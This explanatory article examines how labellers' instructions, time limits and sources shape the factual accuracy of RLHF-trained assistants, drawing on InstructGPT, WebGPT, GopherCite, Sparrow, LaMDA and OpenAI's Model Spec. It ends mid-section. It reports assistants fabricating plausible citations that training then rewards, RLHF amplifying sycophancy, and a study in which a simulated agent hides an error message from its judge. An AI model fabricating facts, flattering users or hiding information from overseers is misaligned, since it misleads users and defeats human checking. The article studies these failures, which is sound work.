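# How human labelling practice and time limits affect the factual accuracy of AI assistants

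## How labellers' judgements shape an assistant's answers

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model that its developer has trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Some of the data for this further training comes from labellers (also called annotators, raters or contractors), whom companies pay to write answers for the model to imitate, or to compare and rate the model's own answers. Many of these answers make factual claims, such as a date, a drug dose or the title of a court case. A labeller can check such a claim, rely on memory, or accept it because it sounds right. The training procedure uses the resulting answer or rating in the same way in each case, so labellers' working conditions may affect the finished assistant's accuracy.

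### From a pretrained model to an assistant

Developers start with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. It holds a good deal of factual knowledge but has not been trained to answer questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI made by further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

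Some researchers have held roughly that a model picks up nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and afterwards learns only a format, a view called the superficial alignment hypothesis. Lambert thinks the hypothesis is wrong, because further training on mathematics problems also raises scores on reasoning tests. Even if a model's knowledge never changed after pretraining, further training could still affect factual accuracy by changing whether the assistant states a guess as fact or admits that it does not know.

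*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the standard three-step method OpenAI used to train its InstructGPT models. The company hired about 40 contractors for this work through Upwork and Scale AI.

1. Labellers wrote demonstrations, that is, answers of the kind the model ought to give. OpenAI had about 13,000 prompts for this step and trained GPT-3 to reproduce the answers token by token, which is supervised fine-tuning. If a demonstration contains a wrong date, the wrong date is what the model learns to produce.
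2. Labellers ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into preference labels, judgements that one answer is better than another. OpenAI used them to train a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, higher for answers that labellers would prefer.
3. The fine-tuned model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model of step 1. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the name for this use of preference labels.

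People judge facts when they write demonstrations, when they rank answers, and when they rate the finished model after training. For these final ratings, OpenAI's labellers gave each output a mark from 1 to 7 and ticked a box if it contained a hallucination. In step 3, the reward model scores answers in place of the labellers, so whatever they tended to miss in step 2 affects the scores of answers that no labeller has read.

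A reward model, which stands in for the labellers, agrees with a labeller about as often as another labeller does. OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other on roughly 73% of comparisons. Its reward models predicted labellers' choices 72.4% of the time when they had trained on those labellers' data and 69.6% of the time when they had not. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, since two labellers who accept the same invented statistic still count as agreeing.

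Developers have added to this recipe since 2022 and now also train assistants on scores from AI graders and on automatic checks, such as whether a calculation's result matches an answer key. Lambert reports that text from stronger AI models has largely replaced human-written demonstrations, while the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. The exact mix of these methods in any current assistant is not public. Human labels are one of several influences on an assistant's accuracy, and human preference labels are probably still an important one.

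### True, supported and plausible claims

A claim is true if it matches the world, supported if the source shown or cited backs it, and plausible if it looks right to a reader who has not checked it. A claim can easily have one of these properties and lack another. For example, an answer that correctly reports an out-of-date encyclopedia is supported but may be false, while a correct date is true but unsupported if its footnote cites a page that never mentions it. An invented study with a believable title and a round number of patients is plausible but neither true nor supported.

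Some researchers have asked labellers to judge different properties of an answer separately. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) did this for GopherCite, a model that answers questions and quotes sources verbatim as evidence. Labellers judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it, and the reward model learned to predict both judgements as well as the labellers' preferences. An answer can still pass both checks and be false if the quoted document is wrong.

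OpenAI drew a similar distinction when it evaluated InstructGPT. To measure support, it used tasks where the answer should contain only what is in a supplied text, such as summaries. On these, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. For claims about the world, OpenAI used TruthfulQA, a set of test questions, on which InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Both models have long since been superseded, and OpenAI acknowledged that the two measures capture only a small part of what truthfulness means.

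*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* includes an example of how a false answer can sound plausible. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, GPT-3 produced a dialogue about the taste of enlightenment that ended in smelly feet, which no labeller would mistake for information. InstructGPT answered that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain out of its altered state, that others connect it with fuelling the body, and that there is no hard scientific evidence for any of these theories. The sober tone and the caveat make this answer sound careful, but it accepts an absurd premise and attributes theories to experts who almost certainly do not exist. One example does not show how often this happens, but a labeller has to look past the tone to mark such an answer down, and might have only the tone to judge by if the question were less absurd.

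A preference label is weaker evidence of truth than any of these verdicts. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in a pair is often incorrect. The labeller may have preferred it because it was clearer or less wrong than the other, and both may be false. The label is evidence of truth only to the extent that the labeller noticed the facts and based the choice on them.

### From comparisons to scores

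The reward model has to turn a pile of such choices into numbers. The usual method rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that statisticians also use to rate sports teams from their results. If answers $i$ and $j$ have scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, the probability that a labeller prefers $i$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

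Only the difference between the scores matters; adding ten to both changes nothing. Training runs the formula backwards. For each comparison the reward model pays a penalty of $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability that it gave to the answer the labeller actually chose. Suppose that labellers choose $i$ in a share $w$ of comparisons. The average penalty is then smallest when the predicted probability equals $w$, which gives

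$$r_i - r_j = \ln\frac{w}{1 - w}.$$

If labellers split evenly between two answers, the difference in score is zero. An answer that wins three times out of four gets an advantage of about 1.10. The formula doesn't account for why labellers chose an answer, so one that wins 64 times in a hundred gets the same advantage whether it was more accurate or merely more detailed.

A pair of answers usually gets only one or a few labels, so the share of wins emerges only over many similar pairs. The reward model has to learn which features the winning answers have in common. If invented detail looks like genuine detail, the model will tend to reward both.

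### A worked example

The following example is an illustration with made-up numbers. A user asks about something obscure. One answer is correct and cautious: it gives what is known and says that the exact figure is uncertain. The other gives a precise figure and cites a study that does not exist. Labellers spot the fabrication with probability $d$, and when they spot it they choose the cautious answer. When they miss it, they choose the detailed answer with probability $p$, since it looks more useful. The fabrication therefore wins with probability

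$$w = (1 - d)\,p.$$

It gets the higher score whenever $w$ exceeds one half, which happens when $d$ is below $1 - 1/(2p)$. With $p = 0.8$, this threshold for $d$ is 0.375.

| Labellers who spot the fabrication ($d$) | Comparisons the fabrication wins ($w$) | Its score advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 0.2 | 64% | 0.58 |
| 0.375 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 40% | −0.41 |
| 0.8 | 16% | −1.66 |

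In this example, every labeller who notices the fabrication rejects it, yet at $d = 0.2$ the reward model still learns to favour it. The outcome depends on labellers' preference for detail as well as the detection rate. If everyone who misses the fabrication prefers the detailed answer, half of the labellers must catch it to stop the model from favouring it. With $p = 0.6$ that threshold falls to about 0.17, and with $p$ at one half or below the model never learns to favour the fabrication.

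It is optimistic to assume that a labeller who spots the fabrication always rejects it. If one in five chooses the detailed answer anyway, the threshold at $p = 0.8$ rises from 0.375 to 0.5. This is plausible, given that OpenAI prioritised helpfulness to the user when its training criteria for InstructGPT conflicted.

Reinforcement learning can then turn a modest score advantage into a large change in behaviour. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive this effect for an idealised version of step 3. The best policy under the reward multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{\beta r}$, then rescales the results to sum to one. Here $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ is how strongly training favours higher scores. Suppose that $\beta = 5$, an arbitrary value, and that the model initially gives only the two answers, equally often. At $d = 0.2$, training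 makes it give the fabrication about 95% of the time, although labellers rejected it in 36% of comparisons. At $d = 0.5$, the share is about 12%. Close to the threshold, a small change in how often labellers notice the fabrication can change which answer the assistant usually gives.

The shift also depends on how often the starting model fabricates. At $d = 0.2$ and the same $\beta$, a model that started at 1% would reach about 15%. Shapira and colleagues show that the shift shrinks towards zero as the starting model gives one kind of answer more consistently, which suggests that poor labels do most damage on questions where its answers were mixed. Their experiments concern sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's false belief, but the theorem covers any bounded measure of an answer's behaviour, so it also applies to fabrication. Real training only approximates the ideal that the theorem assumes.

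The calculation also assumes that the reward model reproduces the labellers' verdicts exactly, which there is some reason to doubt. In tests for *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, the models scored lowest on factual items whose wrong answers had all arisen naturally, and higher when the set included errors that a model had been instructed to make. Two AI models judged the accuracy of the answers in that test, so the finding depends on their judgement. If the finding holds, an assistant can continue to fabricate even where labellers caught most of the errors.

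### What moves the detection rate

People miss factual errors even with the relevant text at hand. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), annotators rechecked summaries from an existing dataset, this time accepting or rejecting suspected errors listed by an AI model. They found errors in 128 of 500 summaries that had been labelled consistent with their source in the dataset. The total number of recorded errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131, so even if the new list is complete, labelling without the suggestions had caught about 76% of them. That is well above the threshold in the worked example, but these errors were easier to catch than a made-up study in an answer about the world, because labellers had a source text containing everything they needed to check.

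Whoever commissions the labelling chooses the instructions, the time allowed for each item and the sources labellers can consult, and each choice can change $d$.

Instructions direct labellers' attention to particular kinds of error. The labelling guide in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) lists fabricated references, invented quotations, non-existent studies and made-up statistics as critical errors that will typically outweigh an answer's other merits. It also lets labellers mark a pair as "Both Fail", so that they do not have to choose between two fabricated answers. Besides affecting $d$, rules like these determine what a labeller does after spotting the problem, and they may lower $p$ by making people warier of detail. Similarly, in *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), annotators comparing answers from models that handle images as well as text agreed with each other more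 once the researchers told them to concentrate on major errors and omissions. Higher agreement is encouraging, but it does not show that they found more of the errors.

Time matters because refuting a claim usually takes longer than reading it. A labeller can read an invented citation in a few seconds, but to establish that the paper doesn't exist, they have to search for it, perhaps in more than one place, and then decide whether failing to find it is enough evidence. A labeller who doesn't have time to do this can judge only whether the citation seems plausible.

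Sources matter because the fact that would settle whether an answer is correct is often not on the labeller's screen. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), a theoretical study, treats this as a flaw in classical RLHF itself, which assumes that the human judge observes everything relevant. In its simulated examples, a software agent could hide an error message from the judge, and reward learning that modelled what the judge could not see performed better than classical RLHF. The simulated judge was a formula with known beliefs about what might be hidden, and no one has such a formula for a real labeller. A more practical remedy is to show labellers the evidence, as GopherCite did with its quotations, or to let them look for it. The three choices also depend on one another. For example, an instruction to verify every citation raises $d$ only if the labeller has a search engine and enough time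 to use it.

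## What published labelling instructions say about facts

A labeller who has to choose between two factual answers needs to know what counts as truthful, how to weigh accuracy against usefulness, whether to look anything up, and how to judge an answer that admits ignorance. OpenAI told its InstructGPT labellers a fair amount about what truthfulness means and how much it should count, but hardly anything about checking facts. Its later guidance covers admissions of ignorance more fully, but when OpenAI described in 2026 who that guidance is for, it did not mention labellers.

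### Choosing the labellers

OpenAI picked InstructGPT's contractors mainly for how they handled sensitive material. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, it wanted people who were alert to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting potentially harmful outputs. It judged candidates in four ways:

- They flagged sensitive text in a set of prompts and answers, and OpenAI compared their flags with those of its own researchers.
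- They ranked several model answers to the same prompt by overall quality, and OpenAI again measured how far they agreed with the researchers.
- They wrote answers to sensitive prompts that called for some nuance, and the researchers marked these from 1 to 7.
- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

When choosing labellers, OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement on the flagging and the ranking, and a mark of 6 for the written answers. It treated these as soft cut-offs and made the final choice subjectively. No test required candidates to check whether a claim was true. A candidate who was good at checking facts might have done better on the ranking, but only if the researchers' own rankings took accuracy into account.

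This was a reasonable way to choose people for the work OpenAI had in mind. Open questions, such as who built the Statue of Liberty, made up 12.4% of its customers' prompts, while requests to generate text, such as an advertisement or a short story, made up 45.6%. Generated text can also contain factual claims, but tact probably mattered more than research skill for much of this work.

### What OpenAI meant by truthful

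For the final evaluations, OpenAI told labellers that a truthful output "contains accurate information, and doesn't mislead the user". For example, a summary should not add details that are missing from the original text, and an output should not make clearly false claims about the world, such as that Hillary Clinton has served time in prison. Outputs should also avoid misleading or dubious information. If a user asks why Clinton went to jail, the model should reject the premise rather than reply that the reasons are unclear.

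The rule about summaries covers whether the source text supports a claim, which a labeller can check by comparing the two texts. The Clinton example is about whether a claim is true, but most labellers could judge it from memory. Many invented facts are harder to recognise. A made-up 1987 trial of a blood pressure drug is not *clearly* false to someone who has never heard of it. OpenAI's warning against information "with questionable authenticity" comes closest to covering this case, since a labeller might well be suspicious of a study they don't recognise. But the instructions printed with the paper contain no direction to search for a claim, no list of acceptable sources and no guidance on how long to spend.

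OpenAI chose truthfulness over honesty as its standard because judging honesty would mean comparing an answer with what the model believes, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* says that researchers cannot infer a model's beliefs. Labellers therefore didn't have to guess what the model believed, but they did have to know what was true, which is at least as hard when the subject is obscure.

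Early in the project, OpenAI asked labellers to mark whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the output. It kept the question about hallucination, one of eleven yes-or-no questions about each output. On tasks with a supplied text, labellers could check the output against it. For a claim about the wider world, a labeller with nothing to consult would also have had to speculate, and had no way to record that they couldn't tell.

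### Helpfulness first in training, truthfulness first in evaluation

OpenAI had labellers put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains that the evaluations used this order "since this is what we really care about". The reward model therefore learned from choices made under different priorities from the ones OpenAI cared about most.

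OpenAI had a practical reason not to put truthfulness first in training. Doing so would probably have meant teaching the model to decline some questions and deciding which ones. The acceptable level of risk differs between applications, and a model that learns to decline some questions may start declining harmless ones. OpenAI left these decisions to future work.

A false answer is often unhelpful as well. Someone who asks for the dose of a drug, for example, gains nothing from the wrong dose, and a labeller who is sure the dose is wrong can reject the answer under either rule. The order matters more when the labeller only has doubts, or when an otherwise useful answer contains an error.

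Suppose one answer gives ten clear steps for growing tomatoes but names the wrong country as the plant's origin, while another is vague but contains no errors. Under the training rule, labellers should prefer the first answer. Under the evaluation rule, they should usually prefer the more truthful answer. OpenAI allowed an exception when the other answer is much more helpful, it is only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task is not in a high-stakes field such as medicine, law or loan applications. In the tomato example, labellers would probably still prefer the first answer. If the question were about combining two medicines and the error concerned an interaction between them, the exception would not apply.

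The exception is sensible, but it depends on what a labeller considers "slightly" less truthful. Labellers might disagree about whether an invented reference in an otherwise sound answer is a minor lapse or a reason to reject the whole answer, and OpenAI gave no rule for deciding. The more recent labelling guide in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* settles this case by classing fabricated references as critical errors.

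### Doubt and admissions of ignorance

OpenAI's instructions covered several kinds of doubt. Labellers could skip a task if it was very unclear. If two outputs were about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, labellers were to give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm an end user, or mark a tie if the task didn't indicate which that was. So the ranking of two fabrications depends on their probable harm rather than on how far each is from the truth. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that labellers imagine which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Otherwise, they had to use their best judgement or ask the researchers in a shared chat room.

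These rules don't cover a labeller who understands the task but doesn't know whether the answer is right. They also contain no explicit rule for abstentions. An answer of "I don't know" misleads nobody but helps very little. Labellers who put truthfulness first should usually rank it above a fabrication they have noticed, but those who put helpfulness first could rank it below one they only suspect. The customer assistant test probably discourages abstention too, since most people would rather get an answer than none, unless they know the answer is wrong.

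The earlier figure of roughly 73% agreement (72.6%, plus or minus 1.5 percentage points) is for the labellers who produced the training data. OpenAI also hired a separate group from the same vendors, who produced no training data and took no screening test. They agreed slightly more often, in 77.3% of comparisons, plus or minus 1.3 points. The screening test therefore did not visibly raise agreement, although the two groups may have judged different answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* also cites earlier work on summaries in which researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Within the training group, two labellers made different choices in more than a quarter of comparisons. Individual habits could explain some of that disagreement, presumably including whether a labeller looks things up.

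### Leaving "quality" undefined

Some researchers have deliberately given labellers much less guidance than this. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) took 720 items, each containing two model answers, from a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. Half the items came from the part about helpfulness and half from the part about harmlessness. The researchers recruited 33 annotators through a graduate computer science course and trained them for an hour, using examples that included hallucinations. They then asked the annotators to judge the "quality" of the answers, without explaining how to interpret the word.

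Each annotator judged the same items in two ways. They rated each answer separately from 1 to 5, and they also compared the two answers side by side and chose the better one or said they had no preference. Two annotators judged each item, and they made the same choice in 59% of the direct comparisons. The researchers also measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The kappa was 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the comparisons, which the researchers describe as moderate.

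Individual annotators were not very consistent either. Their direct choice between two answers matched the preference implied by their separate ratings only 60% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that rating and choosing may measure different aspects of an answer. If so, the task format can affect how much weight annotators give to accuracy, even when the instructions stay the same.

The 59% is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 73%, because a "no preference" option makes exact matches less likely and the people and materials differed. The study also had no group with detailed instructions, so it can't show that the vague wording caused the disagreement.

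Removing such disagreements can discard evidence about factual accuracy. When Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the items on which annotators' scores differed by three points or more, kappa rose to 0.70 or above, and they concluded that the remaining data was high quality. But removing disagreements is bound to raise agreement. Suppose one annotator recognises a fabricated study and gives the answer a 1, while the other finds it impressive and gives it a 5. The filter removes this item, along with the only record that somebody caught the fabrication. An item on which both annotators missed the fabrication stays in the dataset.

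### OpenAI's Model Spec

In May 2024, OpenAI published the first draft of its *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave. It intended to use the document as guidelines for the researchers and labellers (called "AI trainers" in the announcement, *Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024) who produce data for RLHF. OpenAI had not yet used the draft this way, but it had based parts of it on documents already in use for RLHF, so the draft probably gives a fair idea of what OpenAI was asking of its labellers around that time.

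OpenAI's Model Spec contains a clear rule on abstention, which the published InstructGPT instructions lack. When a question may exceed the model's knowledge or reasoning ability, the Model Spec ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Admitting ignorance therefore ranks above giving a wrong answer, even a hedged one.

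To apply this ranking, though, a labeller has to know which answers are right. In the earlier worked example, a labeller compares a correct, cautious answer with a confident one that gives a precise figure from a study that doesn't exist. A labeller who misses the fabrication will think both answers are right, so following the guideline means preferring the fabricated one because it is more confident. The rule may therefore raise $p$, the probability that someone who misses a fabrication prefers it.

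The ranking also gives only an order, with no indication of how much worse one outcome is than the next. Suppose that a labeller is comparing a confident answer with an abstention and thinks that the answer is right with probability $q$. Say that a right answer is worth 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-c$. These values are an illustration and do not come from OpenAI. The answer is worth more than the abstention on average when $q - (1 - q)c$ is above zero, that is, when

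$$q > \frac{c}{1 + c}.$$

If a wrong answer is as bad as a right one is good, $c$ is 1 and the labeller should choose the answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong answer is three times as bad, $c$ is 3 and the labeller should be at least 75% sure. OpenAI's ranking is consistent with any positive $c$, so two labellers who each think an answer has a 60% chance of being right can both follow it and still choose differently. Where a wrong answer could do serious harm, OpenAI did ask for the level of confidence and hedging to reflect the stakes. This amounts to raising $c$ for those questions, but OpenAI gave no figure.

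The draft also recommends that the assistant say "I don't know" or "I'm not sure" when it has no leading guess, and "I think" or "It might be" when it has a guess with a decent chance of being wrong. A labeller can easily see whether an answer contains such a phrase, but it is much harder to judge whether the doubt was justified, so labellers who are short of time might reward the phrase itself.

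Other parts of the draft set aims that can conflict. By default, the assistant should focus on factual accuracy and reliability. It should also be thorough and detailed, without uninformative or redundant text. Detail is often useful, but each added detail may be another claim for the labeller to check.

OpenAI was less sure how firmly an assistant should contradict a user. In its example, a user asks whether the assistant knows that the Earth is flat, and the ideal reply is that the scientific consensus is that the Earth is roughly spherical. When the user insists, the ideal reply is that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that the assistant isn't there to persuade them. In the bad reply, the assistant calls the flat Earth a misconception that contradicts well-established evidence. A labeller working from this example would mark down that accurate answer because the assistant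 pressed the point after already giving the facts once. OpenAI particularly invited comments on this principle, including on how to determine what is factual.

### The Model Spec since 2024

Later versions of the document look less like a labelling guide. The main body of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 edition) consists of direct instructions to the model. In the overview, OpenAI says it trains its models to follow the document's principles, but it does not mention labellers. It gives incorrect medication doses as an example of an "execution error", in which the assistant understands the task but makes a mistake. Its remedies for such errors include having the assistant try to avoid factual mistakes, express uncertainty and give users the information they need to make their own decisions.

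OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) lists the Model Spec's primary audience as employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers, rather than the model itself. The list does not include labellers. They may still work from the Model Spec or something based on it, since OpenAI uses it as a shared framework for training and evaluation. But OpenAI also cautions that the Model Spec does not cover all of its training or every distinction in its internal policies, and describes much of the writing as simplifying existing work. Any instructions labellers receive today could therefore be much more detailed than the public text.

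According to the same account, truthfulness is a default that users can override only with an explicit instruction, whereas context alone can change defaults of tone or style. A labeller applying this rule would fail an answer that distorts the facts to please a user, unless the user had explicitly asked for a different factual stance. OpenAI also rules out white lies that could amount to sycophancy, so politeness does not excuse them.

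OpenAI also says that a good rule should let one reader write an answer that another reader recognises as clearly within the rule or clearly outside it. This is a sensible test for rules about tone or refusals, which readers can judge from the answer alone. It works less well for facts, because two readers can agree that an answer is well within the rules on truthfulness even when its main citation does not exist.

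OpenAI revised its guidance on factual questions again on 18 August 2026. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The guidance on premises is most useful for judging answers to questions with an obviously false premise, such as the ones about Clinton and the flat Earth.

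### What labellers were asked and what they did

Even for InstructGPT, the published instructions are an incomplete record of what labellers were told. They are the version used for the final evaluations, and OpenAI revised its instructions during the project as it changed its measures and found confusing or inconsistent wording. The labellers whose work trained the reward model had a different order of priorities and may have read different definitions. Labellers could also get rulings from the researchers in the chat room, which may have settled questions the written instructions left open.

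Nor can instructions reveal how a labeller carried them out. OpenAI reported how often labellers agreed, but not how often they looked anything up.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI published the approximate number of labellers, the selection criteria, the order of priorities and the wording of its evaluation instructions. Its 2026 account of the Model Spec gives none of these details about the people who label data for its current models. Some of the evidence about more recent guidelines at OpenAI and Google comes from leaked documents.

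## What sources labellers use to judge a factual answer

A labeller can judge a factual claim from memory, search the web for it, or compare it with evidence that the model supplied. Some labellers also have specialist training or use AI tools. These methods catch different errors. In 2021 and 2022, papers from Google, OpenAI and DeepMind (an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company) described four systems whose labellers had a way to check facts: LaMDA, WebGPT, GopherCite and Sparrow. The models are long out of date, but the papers give an unusually full account of what labellers could consult.

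### The labeller's own knowledge

Judging an answer from memory is quick and works for familiar claims, but it fails when the claim is obscure or the labeller shares a common misconception.

Google relied on labellers' memory for part of its work on the conversational model LaMDA (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, *LaMDA*, 2022). If three different labellers all said they knew a claim to be true, Google treated it as common knowledge, which the model could state without looking it up. This is a sensible way to avoid searching for facts like how many legs a horse has, and it protects against one person's odd belief, but it does much less against a popular myth. Three people picked at random will all believe a false claim less than 1% of the time if 20% of people believe it, but about 51% of the time if 80% do.

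Google also asked people to write replies themselves, with and without search tools. Those with tools made well-supported claims more often. LaMDA gave supported information more often than the people without tools, but much less often than the people with them. The experiment tested writing rather than judging, but a labeller who can't recall a fact probably can't check it from memory either.

### Searching for the facts

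For claims that were not common knowledge, Google had its labellers do the research and correct the model's answer:

1. The labeller read a statement from LaMDA and decided whether it made a claim that might need an outside source. Common sense needed no source, and neither did remarks that the model made in an invented persona, such as having baked three cakes last week.
2. For any other claim, the labeller typed queries into a set of tools consisting of a search system, a calculator and a translator. The search system returned short snippets of text, with web addresses for those from the open web.
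3. The labeller could then rewrite the statement so that its claims had good sources, and cited the pages used.
4. Google trained LaMDA on the queries and the rewritten statements, so that the model learned to search and revise in the same way.

In one example, LaMDA wrote in a draft reply that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró. Thoppilan and colleagues point out that Miró was no longer active by the time Gascoigne held her first solo exhibition. Few labellers would have caught this error from memory. The model searched for the two names, found nothing to support the claim, and replaced it with a sourced remark about Gascoigne's background in Japanese flower arrangement.

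Google tested LaMDA on 784 conversation turns. Of the replies that made factual claims, labellers could trace 73.2% to known sources. The model cited a source in 65% of the replies that needed one. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that a sourced claim may still be false, and that LaMDA sometimes misreported what its sources said. Their progress was limited to simple questions of fact, and they did little to compare the labellers' ratings with experts' ratings.

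OpenAI evaluated WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could browse the web, partly by comparing its answers with the top-voted answers on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5). New contractors made the comparisons, with the references removed from WebGPT's answers (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, *WebGPT*, 2021). OpenAI instructed them to use a search engine for any claim that wasn't obvious to them, and warned that answers might contain subtle errors or fabrications.

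Labellers who can search freely can discover that a study was invented or find evidence against a claim. They also have to choose the query, decide which pages to trust and judge when to stop. The WebGPT instructions deliberately allowed some errors by counting an answer as accurate if it had been accurate at any point in the previous ten years. Labellers were also told not to open links in the answers, so they couldn't check whether a linked page supported the claim.

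Nakano and colleagues thought that judging an answer's accuracy without references often took expertise, even with a search engine. They suspected that WebGPT hallucinated less than GPT-3 but did not test this directly, because labellers found subtle hallucinations hard to spot.

### WebGPT and evidence chosen by the model

To collect training data, OpenAI gave labellers evidence instead of asking them to find it. WebGPT searched with Bing, quoted passages from the pages it visited, and then wrote an answer from those passages. A labeller comparing two answers followed this procedure:

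1. Read the question and flag it if it made no sense or should not be answered.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate how trustworthy those references were.
4. Mark how well supported each claim was, and how relevant to the question.
5. Do the same for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers on unsupported and irrelevant information, on the usefulness of what they said, and on coherence.
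7. Choose the more useful answer overall.

A claim counted as supported if it was backed by a reliable reference or was common knowledge. OpenAI did not require labellers to do independent research, which it considered difficult and subjective. In their final choice, labellers were to give the most weight to unsupported information in an answer, ahead of whether it answered the main question. For InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI had labellers put helpfulness first.

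For most of the project, OpenAI required labellers to complete the whole procedure on only a tenth of comparisons and made everything but the final rating optional on the rest. A comparison still took about ten minutes on average. The reward model learned only from the final rating, so it received no direct signal about which claim had made an answer lose. When OpenAI added some of the other judgements to the training, the model's accuracy did not noticeably improve.

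WebGPT did well by the standards of 2021. Labellers preferred its answers to those written by people using the same browser 56% of the time, and to the top Reddit answers 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to draw out common misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. Its labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time, counting a tie against a clear choice as half an agreement. Nakano and colleagues argue that judging whether sources support an answer should improve agreement. The rate was about the same as InstructGPT's, but the tasks were too different for this comparison to show whether they are right.

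WebGPT's developers worried mainly that labellers saw only the evidence the model had picked. Training would then reward the model for quotations that labellers found convincing, even when these gave an unfair picture. The model could also choose poor sources. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish would bring success, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Citations also made such answers look more authoritative, which could lead users to rely on them too much.

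### GopherCite and the two tick boxes

DeepMind's GopherCite gave each answer with a single quotation, which software could force to match the source word for word. According to *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, DeepMind told labellers at the start that the answers came from an untrustworthy model. They were to use only the information on the screen, without Google Search, and to assume that Wikipedia was always correct.

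Labellers ticked one box if an answer was "plausible", meaning a reasonable, on-topic reply, and another if it was "supported", meaning the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. If only one answer earned both ticks, labellers were to prefer it. Otherwise they could favour the more helpful, shorter or more fluent answer, and they had to explain their choice in at least seven words.

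Labellers could still use their own knowledge to reject an answer. If they knew it was false, they were not to tick "supported", however good the quotation looked. They were also not to tick it if they needed outside information to be convinced that the answer was true. A labeller therefore had to accept a bad source unless they knew enough about the subject to catch it.

The published instructions describe every quotation as coming from Wikipedia, although GopherCite's best results used pages from across the web. Labellers accepted a quotation from a page promoting Alaskan salmon as support for an answer about where wild sockeye comes from. The answer may well be right, but a seller's page is not a neutral source. Labellers saw the page's title but not its web address.

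Labellers judged 80% of GopherCite's answers to a small set of short factual questions both plausible and supported, compared with 83.5% for answers and evidence selected by humans. On ELI5 questions, which call for explanations, GopherCite scored 67%. When it declined the roughly 30% of questions for which the reward model scored its answers lowest, its results rose to about 90% on the short questions and 80% on ELI5. Labels about support therefore helped teach the model when to abstain, at least where its answer would have been unsupported.

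### Sparrow and evidence in conversation

DeepMind then used the same idea in a chatbot. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, which could either reply directly or first search Google and use the result. Labellers read an unfinished conversation with several possible next replies and picked the best. If a reply used a search result, the passage appeared beside it, and labellers also gave feedback on that reply. The passage let them check a claim without doing their own research.

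In a separate task, labellers tried to make Sparrow break one rule, then recorded whether it had. Some rules covered falsehoods that labellers might otherwise overlook, such as Sparrow claiming to have a physical body. Labellers assigned one of these rules knew to look for that kind of error.

When Sparrow gave evidence for an answer to a factual question, labellers judged the answer supported and plausible 78% of the time. However, Glaese and colleagues report that labellers often lacked the knowledge or context to judge whether a statement was faithful to its evidence, even though they had completed an interactive tutorial and comprehension checks.

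Suppose a passage says that a drug halved the risk of a heart attack, from 2% to 1%, and the chatbot tells the user that the drug prevents half of all deaths from heart disease. The numbers look similar and the passage is on the right subject, but a heart attack is not the same as a death from heart disease. A labeller who misses the difference will tick "supported" even with the passage in front of them.

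### Supported answers that are false

DeepMind also tested how far an answer's being supported by its quotation differs from its being true. Labellers judged GopherCite's answers to TruthfulQA questions in two ways. In one test, they saw each answer with its quotation and used the usual two boxes. In the other, they saw the answer without the quotation, alongside the correct and incorrect answers supplied with TruthfulQA.

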